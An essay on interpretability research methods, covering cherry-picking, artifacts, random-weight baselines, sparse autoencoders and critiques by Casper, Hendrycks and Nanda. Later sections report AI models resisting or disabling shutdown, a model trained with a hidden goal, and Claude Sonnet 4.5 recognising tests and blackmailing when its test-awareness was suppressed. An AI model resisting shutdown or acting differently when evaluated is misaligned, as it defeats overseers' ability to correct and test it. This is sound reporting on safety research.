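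Their first example is Hooke's observation of cells. A flaw in a lens can smear an image or add a flare, but it won't produce rows of little chambers. They made the same argument about DeepDream, whose images they thought were too complex to reflect anything but structure inside the network. Their third example is the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1, which form a curve of positive weights surrounded by small negative or zero ones when printed as a grid. They also gave a quantitative example, scaling laws, which are the clean regularities that appear when researchers plot neural network performance on logarithmic axes.

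Their boldest claim is that findings like these count as evidence "even if they're cherry picked". Hooke's picture would show something real even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull things and never mentioned them.

If a pattern is intricate enough, it is unlikely to be a product of chance even if the researcher picked it from any realistic number of cases. Suppose that chance alone would produce a pattern as good as the published one in a fraction p of cases, and that the researcher looked at N cases and published the best. The probability that chance produced at least one such pattern is at most N × p. If p is one in a thousand, a search through all 10,000 or so neurons of InceptionV1 should turn up about ten such patterns by chance, so publishing the best one proves nothing. If p is one in a trillion, the probability that the same search would turn up even one by chance is at most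 one in a hundred million.

Particle physicists used the same reasoning to set a numerical threshold. In the 1960s they looked for new particles as bumps in graphs, and by convention a bump counted as evidence if chance would produce it in a given bin only 0.27 per cent of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), they tightened this to 0.0064 per cent when someone pointed out how many graphs the field plotted each year. Over 1,000 bins, chance would produce an average of about 2.7 bumps that met the old threshold and about 0.06 that met the new one.

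The physicists could do this because they could calculate p. Olah and Jermyn did not calculate it for their examples, but judged that the patterns are orders of magnitude past the bar. That judgement seems safe for the animals in DeepDream, but much less safe for an ordinary neuron whose top twenty images look mostly like fur. Much of the published work concerned neurons rather than anything as striking as DeepDream.

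Physics has its own dispute over striking pictures. The historian Peter Galison described a tradition of physicists who would accept a "golden event", a single photograph so clear that they felt no need for further data. Kent Staley replied that discoveries based on golden events had also used statistical arguments. If Staley is right, physicists still have to ask how often something else could have produced such a picture, though for a golden event the answer is very rarely.

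### Who rules out the artifact?

Complexity is good evidence that a structure isn't noise, but the structure could still be an artifact. An instrument can produce the same intricate false structure every time, and in that case N × p doesn't help rule it out, because the false result isn't rare.

Electron microscopists found a bag-shaped membranous structure in certain bacteria and named it the mesosome. Hudson (2003), in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology*, dates the discovery to the 1950s and 1960s and its retraction to the late 1970s and early 1980s. *Defending Robustness* (1994) recounts how microscopists took their images as evidence for mesosomes for fifteen years, using specimens they had prepared by various techniques, before they concluded that the preparation had created the structure. Mesosomes were detailed and skilled people saw them repeatedly, so they would have met the standard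 of looking too structured to be false.

Researchers faced the same difficulty with ribosomes, the particles in which cells make proteins, and overcame it. *Ribosomes or the particles of Palade* describes how George Palade worried about "artifact versus reality", since the chemicals that preserve a specimen can create structures that were never in it. He checked that the particles still appeared when he used a different preservative. This was the right kind of check, but even several methods of preparation can share a fault, as they did with the mesosome.

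Olah and Jermyn knew of an equivalent in their own field: saliency maps, which are images that mark the parts of a photograph that mattered to a network's decision. Some look beautifully structured, but much of that structure is just the outlines of things in the photograph. They concluded that a researcher must consider every possible source of a pattern before treating it as evidence about the network, and warned that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

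This rule is sound, but it requires somebody to list the other possible sources of a pattern and rule them out, so a reader can no longer identify a signal just by looking at a striking picture. The person who does this is usually the one who found the pattern and hopes it is real. The sociologist Harry Collins thought such judgements were circular in general, because scientists trust an instrument if it gives correct results and trust a result if it comes from a good instrument. He concluded that scientists settle the matter by negotiating within their community.

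The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects philosophers' replies to Collins. One reply, which closely resembles the signal of structure, is that Galileo's early telescope might well have produced false spots of light near Jupiter, but would hardly have produced spots that eclipsed one another and obeyed Kepler's law of planetary motion.

Ian Hacking added two strategies, intervention and confirmation by instruments that work on different principles. An example of intervention is injecting fluid into a cell and seeing the cell change as expected. The encyclopedia's entry states that none of these strategies guarantees a result.

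The examples from neural networks meet these standards to varying degrees. The curve weights meet them best. Researchers can read the weights directly, without a lens or preservative that might distort them, and the weights are the numbers the network computes with. Researchers can also edit them to see whether the neuron changes as predicted. Olah and colleagues did process the weights a little, by multiplying two successive sets together and ignoring a step between them, but it is hard to see how that could produce a curve. In DeepDream, the starting photograph and the optimization procedure both shape the result, but neither contains any birds or dogs, so those must come from what the network learned. It is harder to tell how much of the fine texture in a feature visualization comes from the network, because the constraints on the optimization affect it too.

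Researchers can also test for other sources directly by running the same method on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any structure that appears must come from the data, the method or the network's design. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a similar 2009 neuroscience study, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to photographs of people. The test takes little compute, because twenty randomized copies are enough for a finding to reach the conventional 5 per cent threshold for significance.

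In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on language models with SAEs trained on copies of the same models with random weights. SAEs are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE, had another language model describe each feature, and scored how well the description predicted where the feature fired. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones. When the researchers fed a trained model meaningless noise in place of each word, the scores fell to near chance.

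This result gives both sides some support. The scores missed a real difference, which Heap and colleagues found by looking at how many distinct words activated each feature. In the trained models, features in deeper layers were less tied to single words than those in earlier layers, but the random copies did not show this pattern. This closely matches Olah and Jermyn's warning about summary numbers. But a reader who saw a tidy feature from a random copy would have been looking at real structure in the English language, not something the model had learned.

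SAEs also raise a problem that the early work on neurons did not have. Anyone who opens InceptionV1 can find neuron 4e:55, but a striking feature from one SAE training run may be missing from the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data and changed only the random initialization. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent were shared between runs. A feature missing from other runs could still be useful, but Paulo and Belrose advise against treating an SAE's features as a complete list of those the model "truly" uses.

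### Did the field lack a paradigm?

Much of the defence depends on the premise that interpretability was preparadigmatic, which some researchers in the field reject. They argue that the field inherited a paradigm, though not a very productive one, from computational neuroscience. Neuroscientists already thought of brains as representing things in a hierarchy from simple to abstract, and in 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were looking for the images that most excite a neuron. In their view, interpretability even inherited its idea of what deserves publication. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 Goh and his colleagues reported one in CLIP that responded to Donald Trump.

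Other researchers maintain that the field still has no paradigm good enough to build on. They want one that explains existing findings, applies widely and predicts new results. They think the leading candidates fall short, including the first claim of *Zoom In*, that features correspond to directions. If a researcher cannot find a direction that represents some concept, the claim may be false, the dataset may be poor, or the network may not use that concept. Nobody has defined "feature" precisely enough to determine which.

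The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since researchers in a field can share a paradigm and be unhappy with it. Kuhn admitted that his line between the periods before and after a paradigm was too schematic, and that each of the competing schools in the early period has something much like a paradigm.

The dispute affects the standard of evidence, because if interpretability inherited the methods of neuroscience, it also inherited ways of judging them. Olah and colleagues wrote that interpretability had no shared sense of how to evaluate work, but also that their seven lines of evidence about curve detectors seemed to meet the standards of neuroscience. The appeal to neuroscience is the stronger argument, because it gives critics a standard to check the work against. The lack of a paradigm, even if real, may explain why researchers couldn't agree on a score for interpretability, but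 they didn't need an agreed score to report how many neurons they had looked at.

### The sciences that succeeded

The appeal to history also has a selection problem. Olah and Jermyn cite cells, the spectra of stars and superconductivity as striking qualitative discoveries, but these are famous because of the research they led to. They show that a qualitative discovery can found a science. A list of successes can't show how often that happens, so it can't tell us whether the pictures from InceptionV1 were likely to do the same. The fifty years in which scientists neglected the microscope don't help either, because scientists have also neglected instruments that deserved neglect, and those cases are rarely written about.

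Progress after Hooke's discovery was also slower than the example suggests. *Micrographia* appeared in 1665, and Schwann made his claims about cells 174 years later. Hooke had found something real, as the signal of structure would suggest, but he could not learn from the drawing what cells do or how widespread they are. Schwann knew far more, and one of his three claims was still wrong.

A historian could estimate the rate that the argument depends on. Electron microscopy in the 1950s would be a good place to start, since it led to reports of both the ribosome and the mesosome. The historian would list the new structures that microscopists reported in that decade, including the forgotten ones, and count those that biologists still accept.

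## The case against arguments built on selected examples

In the year *Zoom In* appeared, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), two researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory, argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that this style of work had already misled people. They blamed "illusory progress" on researchers who trusted their intuitions without testing them. Earlier critics had mostly complained that nobody agreed on what interpretability meant or was for, whereas Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know how researchers had come to accept particular mistakes.

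They begin with a case in which intuition fails. In many dimensions, most values drawn from a bell curve lie far from its peak, whereas in one dimension most lie near it. If each of an image's d pixels varies independently around mid-grey with a variance of 1, the average squared distance from a uniformly grey image is d, and the distance itself is close to √d. With 10,000 pixels, nearly every image is between 97 and 103 units from the grey one. The grey image is the most probable, but none of the images anyone would actually draw from this distribution looks like it.

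Feature visualization can mislead in this way. Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to random noise. Optimizing an image to excite the neuron may produce a plain grey square, although the images that excite it in practice look like television static, so anyone who saw only the optimized image would describe the neuron wrongly.

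Leavitt and Morcos's best evidence concerns saliency maps, which Olah and Jermyn would later warn about too. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' learned parameters with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar ones. Because people also notice edges, the maps looked right whether or not they reflected the network. In Leavitt and Morcos's words, the methods gave "the answer we wanted to hear". In one experiment the maps did not help people predict a network's answers, and in another they helped only weakly. By then researchers had already applied such methods to medical images.

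The evidence against single-neuron examples is more mixed. Researchers often measured a neuron's class selectivity, which is how much its response varies between classes such as breeds of dog. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues silenced units one at a time and found that highly selective units mattered no more than less selective ones. Another group silenced many units together and concluded that selectivity helped a little. A study of language networks found that units selective for linguistic features mattered more than others.

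Silencing a neuron is also an imperfect test, because the rest of the network was trained with that neuron present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained new networks with a penalty on class selectivity. These networks largely performed as well with less selectivity, and some performed better. This result undermines the assumption that a neuron must be important if it is easy to label. It is less relevant to InceptionV1's curve detectors, which respond to curves in many classes of object and so have little class selectivity to begin with.

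### What would count as a strong claim

To show what they wanted instead, Leavitt and Morcos took one vague idea and strengthened it in stages.

| Grade | Claim | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of a network's function. | "Foundation" is too vague for any result to refute. |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, researchers should find selective neurons. | Researchers can test this, but it gives no baseline for how many such neurons chance would produce. |
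| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, silencing selective neurons should lower accuracy. | This names a cause, an experiment and an expected result. |
| Strong | Silencing curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If networks rely more on combinations of neurons, removing a combination that represents curves should do more damage. | This adds the size of the effect and a rival explanation with its own prediction. |

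Most of the published pictures support a weak claim. Leavitt and Morcos thought that proving something exists usually explains little unless there was already strong evidence against its existence. Olah and his co-authors could fairly appeal to that exception, because many researchers doubted in 2020 that such features existed. They could also object to being listed among authors who make claims "based solely on visualization or qualitative properties". That reasonably describes much of *Feature Visualization*, but *Zoom In* proposed testing circuits by editing their weights, which is close to what the strong claim requires.

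Leavitt and Morcos thought researchers could keep using intuition and pictures, but should be more sceptical the more a picture impressed them and should show where a chosen example falls in the full range of cases. They warned that selecting examples by eye can lead to cherry-picking even when nobody intends it.

By 2022 the complaint extended well beyond work on neurons and saliency maps. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Tilman Räuker and colleagues surveyed more than 300 works on the inner workings of networks and reported that cherry-picking was common across the interpretability literature. The circuits researchers therefore shared this habit with their wider field.

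### Casper and the flattering example

Stephen Casper, a co-author of that survey and a PhD student at MIT, made the most detailed case against the early circuits work in his *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of twelve blog posts from 2023. He also discussed the series with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Casper mainly valued interpretability as a way to find and fix faults in AI systems, and judged the field by whether it had produced tools for that. He criticized work ranging from *Feature Visualization* to Anthropic's research on language models. He discussed his arguments with Olah and with Neel Nanda, a co-author of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and Nanda corrected a mistake in his draft.

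Casper objected to papers that built an argument from one chosen example after another, with no rigorous evaluation. He accepted a well-chosen picture at the top of a paper, which helps readers grasp an idea quickly, and admitted to choosing flattering ones himself. He compared the cover image of *Feature Visualization* with random pictures from OpenAI Microscope, a website that shows visualizations of units in many networks. The random pictures came from a deep layer of the network Inception-v4. They were much harder to describe and, in his experience, typical. This was an impression from a different network, and other researchers have since measured how typical such neurons are.

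Casper also reconsidered neuron 4e:55, which responds to cats, foxes and cars, although he thought the cars looked more like pool tables. He called it a "great hypothesis" that the neuron is polysemantic, but thought the evidence fell short of a complete or robust understanding of it. The article had used dataset examples to confirm its reading of the optimized images. Casper asked why it needed the optimized images at all, since people in a 2020 experiment had predicted neurons' responses better from dataset examples.

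One reader replied that *Feature Visualization* had answered this. It shows neurons whose dataset examples look alike, and optimized images that reveal which aspect of the photographs each neuron responds to. Casper accepted that the two kinds of picture work well together and said he had never heard anyone claim that optimized images were simply better. He still thought the field would have done better with less intuition and more testing on tasks.

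The reader was right about the method's purpose. For the dog-fur neuron described earlier, several optimized images and dataset examples corrected a first impression. But both kinds of picture usually show only what activates a neuron most strongly, so they can be consistent with each other and still leave out something else the neuron responds to moderately.

### How best cases steer a field

Casper's central charge is that if everyone publishes their best cases and researchers choose between methods by comparing them, the field will favour methods with excellent best cases, even if their average and worst cases are poor. Casper called this Goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart's warning that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. A single neuron is enough to support the claim that a dog-head neuron exists, but a method is meant for other people to use on neurons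 that nobody has looked at yet, so its usual performance matters more than its best.

Suppose two methods produce explanations whose quality follows a bell curve. The steady method averages 5 points with a standard deviation of 1, and the erratic one averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2. Researchers try each method on 100 neurons and publish the best result. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the published result scores about 7.5 for the steady method and about 9 for the erratic one. Readers will prefer the erratic method, even though its worst result is about −1, compared with about 2.5 for the steady method.

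Random samples would reverse the ranking, because readers would then compare an average of about 5 with one of about 4, and they would also see some of the failures. Disclosing the selection, as *Feature Visualization* does in a caption that calls its pictures "hand-picked", solves only part of the problem. Readers then know not to take the pictures as typical, but they have nothing else by which to compare methods.

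Casper cared about the worst case because he was concerned with safety. An engineer looking for a dangerous fault in a model can't choose which neurons contain it, so a method that works well only on other neurons doesn't help. Casper considered selected examples "not an acceptable standard" for work that its supporters promote as a way to protect people.

His reasoning about incentives is sound, but he did not show how far it explains which methods the field adopted. Showing this would require a history of which methods researchers chose and what persuaded them. Saliency maps fit the argument well, since researchers adopted them widely for their convincing pictures before anyone ran the random-weights test. Feature visualization fits less well, because its inventors recommended it as one source of evidence among several.

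### Many circuits to choose from

Casper next charged that Olah and colleagues had picked a few circuits from a vast number of possible ones without correcting for that selection. If two neighbouring layers have 500 neurons each, and a candidate circuit consists of three neurons in the first layer and one in the second, there are about 20.7 million ways to choose the three and 500 ways to choose the one, or about 10 billion candidates.

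The correction works like the N × p calculation described earlier. After a search through 10 billion candidate circuits, a pattern would meet the usual 5 per cent threshold only if chance would produce it less than once in 200 billion cases. Researchers looked at far fewer circuits than that, because they followed large weights and neurons they already understood, but they didn't report how many.

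Casper and Olah disagree about the evidence itself. Olah and Jermyn later argued that some patterns are intricate enough to count as evidence even if somebody cherry-picked them, so they would pass any correction for selection. That is plausible for the regular weights between curve detectors. Casper thought even those weights supported only a great hypothesis, and that it was "fraught" to pick neurons that wire together and build a story around them. His objection is stronger for circuits whose neurons have vaguer labels, because a researcher can make more combinations of vague labels sound sensible.

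A researcher who is free to cut away parts of a network can also create a circuit as easily as discover one. In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues took networks with random weights and removed the connections that harmed performance on a task. The remaining part could perform the task, though nobody had trained its weights. When a reader asked why such a circuit shouldn't work on new cases, Casper conceded that it might, but argued that a part which does something on its own doesn't necessarily do the same thing inside the full network.

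This is a serious problem for studies that find a circuit by deleting everything else. It is less serious for the circuits in *Zoom In*, because *Zoom In* examined the weights between neurons in the intact network.

### Easy tasks and tidy explanations

Later work on language models raised a different concern, which was how researchers selected their tasks. Researchers had explained how a small network adds numbers on a clock face, and how a language model works out that "Mary" should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Casper complained that authors did not say why they had chosen such tasks. If a team tries several tasks and publishes only the one it can explain, readers never learn how often it failed. He thought that some results could therefore come from p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a publishable answer, but he did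 not show that anyone had done this.

He also thought that easy tasks concealed the hardest part of the work, coming up with a hypothesis. He told Filan that a researcher must first form a hypothesis about what the network computes and then test it, and he saw good progress on testing. Forming the hypothesis is simple for clock arithmetic, because a person can write down a solution before examining the network. But engineers use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to solve with a simple program. He compared finding hypotheses for those problems to automatically translating between programming languages, which computer scientists have long found difficult.

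Filan was not convinced that understanding neural networks had to be so hard. He pointed out that researchers have every weight of the network, and that programmers already have tools that reveal useful facts about code without explaining all of it. He also suggested that toy problems might teach researchers which kinds of structure make a network understandable, so that they could build networks that way. Casper liked both ideas. He knew of few tools like the programmers' for trained networks. He said there was plenty of work on building more interpretable networks, but he thought the AI safety community gave it too little attention.

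Another reader defended toy work more broadly, arguing that understanding small mechanisms can be useful in many ways that are hard to predict, and that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that solved real ones. Casper found this "completely plausible" but "a little hand-wavy". He replied that toy work should eventually lead to competitive tools, and that he saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of circuits research.

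Six years is a short time in the history of cell biology but a long time in machine learning. The argument from unpredictable benefits also has the same weakness as the appeal to Hooke and Schwann, since people remember the toy problems that turned out to be useful. It justifies continuing some of this work, but a funder can't use it to decide how much.

Casper's last complaint about evidence was that researchers too often judged explanations by whether they seemed right. His example was Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units*, which measured how easily people could form a hypothesis about a neuron from its dataset examples, in the redesigned model and in an ordinary one. He called this a textbook case of evaluation by intuition. The study deserves more credit than that, because it compared a sample of neurons with a control, as few earlier studies had done. But it measured how many neurons *look*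 understandable, and people can easily form a hypothesis that is wrong. Casper therefore wanted researchers to test whether an explanation lets them do something with the model.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* expresses the same doubt more bluntly. Its author recalls giving a presentation on interpretability and getting stuck when someone asked what the point was. The author found feature visualizations pretty but wondered whether they were useful, or even reliable. The author admits that these first reactions are feelings and "not real arguments", but they suggest that the pictures had stopped persuading some of the people who presented them.

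### What Casper conceded

Casper's position was milder than some of his phrases suggest. He thought all the works he criticized made fairly compelling cases for their hypotheses, and he singled out the curve detector studies for their thoroughness. He agreed that the field "absolutely" needed exploratory work, including toy models and new concepts. He wanted researchers to label such work as exploratory and explain how it might lead to something practical.

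He told Filan that most interpretability research in AI safety went into basic understanding, and that he wanted a more even balance between that and applied work. His reasons were that powerful AI might arrive soon, leaving little time for indirect benefits, and that applied work gives clearer signs of whether a field is making progress. He agreed with Olah that interpretability had been largely preparadigmatic, but he took this as a reason to move towards engineering.

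Olah and his co-authors do not appear to have published a point-by-point reply, but they have answered part of the critique. They had already called their claims speculative and their evidence for universality anecdotal, and a year later Olah and Jermyn defended qualitative evidence at length. None of this explains why the early articles did not say how many neurons and circuits the researchers had examined. In a later exchange, Casper gave Olah and colleagues full credit for saying how much remained to be done. By then he was concerned about misconceptions among the public and in government.

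### Cycles of excitement

The harshest overall verdict came two years after Casper's series, in Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization. He and Hiscott argued that new findings had "routinely generated short-term excitement" and that none had lasted. They went through the field's methods in turn, starting with feature visualizations, which they said were often abstract and strange unless cherry-picked.

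A 2021 study of BERT, a language model from Google, shows how a selected example can mislead. Researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron and found a convincing pattern. When they repeated the search in a different dataset, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence. Anyone who had stopped after the first dataset would have had a striking, publishable result without learning that the pattern was absent from the second.

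Results on larger models were also disappointing. In 2023 researchers at DeepMind spent months tracing one ability in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They found a group of components that seemed responsible, but these performed worse when the researchers slightly changed the format of the task. Researchers then had great hopes for sparse autoencoders, but DeepMind found that the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In March 2025 it announced that it was giving sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

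Hendrycks and Hiscott also gave a general reason to expect mechanistic interpretability to fail. They doubted that anyone could compress the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights fill terabytes, into a paragraph without losing the rare cases where danger often lies. Instead, they recommended studying patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Hendrycks helped to develop this approach, which competes with the work they criticized.

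Their history has the same weakness as the articles they criticize. They present five disappointing cases without saying how they chose them or what they left out. These cases prove that excitement exceeded what the evidence supported on several occasions, but not that the returns were "roughly nonexistent".

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, by contrast listed some of the field's successes. He wrote that in 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of tracing a network's decisions to design a record-setting image classifier. He added that the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated sequences, led to better designs for another type of model. These examples are also selected, but a single real success is enough to refute a claim that nothing has lasted. Potts largely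 agreed with the critics about safety, where he still had no success story to cite and thought that gains had come mostly from testing models' behaviour.

Some researchers explain the cycles by comparing interpretability with work on making models more capable, where a weak idea soon fails on a public benchmark. In interpretability, a weak idea can survive until someone makes the effort to debunk it. If they are right, equally careful researchers in the two fields could have very different track records.

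### The charge of deference

In December 2025 some of the researchers being criticised agreed with part of the criticism. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and other researchers at Google DeepMind described "a strong bias among interpretability researchers (including ourselves)" towards exciting and fancy techniques. They gave the example of a model that had disabled a script meant to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning instead of analysing its neurons, and the reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

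A commenter thanked Nanda for changing course openly, then blamed the community's "genius worship culture" and named Olah as an example. Olah, the commenter wrote, was a close friend of the community's "inner circle", his approach had dominated for years, and the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". The commenter was evidently Hendrycks, having mentioned leaving interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper that Hendrycks led, and linked to his essay with Hiscott.

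Hendrycks could fairly claim some foresight. Posting as Dan H, he had earlier listed feature visualization among the AI safety community's weaker bets and complained that the community paid far more attention to a topic once familiar groups took it up. But one team's change of direction does not settle whether the approach has failed. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who works on circuits at OpenAI, responded to the wider retreat by calling reports of the ambitious programme's death "greatly exaggerated" and pointing to simpler and more faithful circuits.

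So many readers disagreed with the comment that its author asked them to mark which parts they rejected. One replied that people worship heroes everywhere and that it can be healthy to have someone to live up to. Another argued that a few people achieve far more than others and that a community should be able to recognize them. But this reader agreed that this community had overvalued curiosity and theory relative to simple baselines.

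Neither reply addressed the part of the charge about evidence, that researchers accepted Olah's claims on weaker grounds than they would have accepted from someone else. Olah is clearly prominent. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* calls him a "superstar", and he helped found both the journal and the research programme. But people may follow a prominent researcher because the work is good, or because his team has money, jobs and models to study. Casper's series also shows that members of the community could criticize Olah's work in detail, and that he was willing to discuss the criticism with them.

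To test the charge, one could collect claims of similar scope from Olah's articles and from articles by less famous authors, then compare how often later researchers tried to reproduce each group's claims before building on them.

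## The case for judging interpretability by tasks and measures

In 2023 Casper criticized some of the field's best-known researchers and asked for benchmarks and useful tools. By the end of 2025, several of those researchers were asking for something similar. They wanted each finding to let someone predict or do something they couldn't without it. They no longer considered a convincing picture or a good score on one of the field's own measures enough.

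The fullest statement of this view is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind published on 1 December 2025. Their team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Now they start from a goal, which they call a North Star, such as being able to tell whether a future AI system is deceiving people. Nobody can study that system yet, so they choose a proxy task that they can score objectively today. They consider a proxy task good if success on it would convince them that they had come closer to the goal.

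The task can be as small as predicting the effect of a certain change inside a model. For example, some of the same researchers had claimed that a language model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations. If that is right, removing the direction should make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and it does. In a more demanding task, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Nanda and his co-authors admire this experiment but point out that the colleagues could search the training documents, a few of which were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful methods amounted to a clever text search.

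The early circuits work meets this standard better than one might expect. Setting a car neuron's wheel weights to zero and predicting that it will stop firing is a small proxy task. But Nanda and colleagues also want at least one test whose result makes sense to someone outside interpretability. They would be less impressed by a feature that affects the model and whose top examples seem to concern tests than by evidence that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts makes the model resort to blackmail more often. Most of the evidence in *Feature Visualization* would not meet this requirement, because it consists of optimized images and top examples.

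### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

In their main example, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail in a simulated workplace, on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The measured rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognized one, so the tests were measuring its awareness of being tested.

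Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic partly solved the problem with a steering vector. To make one, researchers give the model two prompts that differ in a single respect, here whether the situation looks like a test, and subtract one set of activations from the other:

v = a(test) − a(real)

While the model works on a new problem, the researchers replace its activations h with h − cv, where v is the vector and c sets the strength of the change. This makes the model less likely to treat the situation as a test. With its awareness of being tested partly suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved roughly 8 per cent of the time. The best vector came from just one pair of prompts, and finding it did not require identifying a neuron or tracing a circuit.

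In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues raise the main doubt about the figure, which is that the vector might contain something related to misbehaviour as well as to tests. Subtracting it would then create the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it. They don't think this happened, but Lindsey told them that several other vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. The rate of 8 per cent therefore depends on the choice of vector as well as on the model, so a reader needs to know how many vectors the team tried, just as a reader of *Zoom In* needs to know how many circuits its authors looked at.

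The experiment supports the existence claim that Sonnet 4.5 can misbehave in these scenarios when it is less aware of being tested. That was enough to show Anthropic couldn't take the 0 per cent at face value. The experiment doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, especially since Nanda and colleagues consider today's alignment tests "highly contrived".

### A taste for "exciting" techniques

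Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which the field had spent years on, did no better than the simple vector. Nanda and colleagues admit that in 2024 they would have predicted that SAEs would help with this sort of problem. This case is one reason they confess to a bias toward "exciting" techniques, which they say often leads to poor tactical decisions. Each layer of complexity adds another setting to tune and more places for bugs. They now try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to elaborate ones only when those fail. They also no longer believe that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous than methods that don't.

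One finding complicates Nanda and colleagues' main example of simple methods working. After they reworded the prompt, the model that had disabled its shutdown script always complied. But Palisade, a research organization, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialize in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the new wording. Nanda and colleagues could only guess at the reason because they had no access to those models' internals.

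The confession is about the choice of methods, not examples, so it doesn't prove that the early articles were cherry-picked, but it does suggest a motive unrelated to Distill. Nanda and colleagues expect curiosity-driven science to be over-represented in the field because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. This is the impression of people who know the field well, but they offer no count to support it.

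### Would numbers have served the early field better?

Research on sparse autoencoders offers a way to answer this, because it had numbers from the start. An SAE takes a list of activations x and approximates it as a sum of learned directions:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is the direction for one feature, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. In the basic version, training minimizes

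‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the f's to zero, so that only a few features are active at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Researchers therefore compare designs by plotting error against the number of active features, and count a design as progress if it has less error for the same number.

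Researchers often express a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) error through the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 8.0 when researchers replace the activations with zeros, and is 3.25 when they replace them with the SAE's approximation. The SAE has then recovered (8.0 − 3.25) / (8.0 − 3.0), or 95 per cent, of the loss.

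The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that improved such scores. In hindsight, they think they made "significant tactical errors" by guiding their work by the scores rather than by proxy tasks. Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* had drawn them to SAEs, which they hoped would turn any activation into an interpretable form. In the first six months after the paper, they learned little about whether this was possible, though they did find that nothing broke when they applied SAEs to very large models. They could not say what a better score meant or how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

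The invented SAE above shows why this is difficult. The missing 5 per cent might be noise, or it might include a rare concept that a safety researcher needs to find. According to Nanda and colleagues, larger SAEs capture new concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so at least some of the missing part is meaningful.

The team learned more from downstream tests, which applied SAEs to practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, because it would rely on real concepts rather than accidents of the training examples. This was mostly false. One study found SAEs better for detecting personal information, but even there the SAE did worse when the data were all in English. SAEs also performed poorly when researchers used them to make a model forget things.

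SAEs were good at finding things that nobody was looking for. In one project, researchers studying why language models make things up found features that seemed to fire only for people or places the model could recall facts about. By steering a model with these features, they could make it invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answer to an easy question. Nanda and colleagues concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to collect a dataset of examples. They made SAEs a lower priority because the field had invested too heavily in them, not because they thought SAEs were useless.

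Olah and Jermyn made a similar claim about pictures, that they are best at suggesting hypotheses. The reconstruction scores did little to help researchers discover what SAEs were good for.

Anthropic had a different experience with tanh regularization, the new training method whose numbers had misled Olah and Jermyn's team. The usual penalty is proportional to a feature's activation, so two features with activations of 1 receive the same total penalty as one feature with an activation of 2, even though the second arrangement uses fewer features. The tanh function levels off near 1, so it comes closer to counting the active features. It gives the two weaker features a total penalty of about 1.52 and the stronger one about 0.96. Training an SAE with this penalty therefore favors using fewer features, but that does not make the features it uses any easier to understand.

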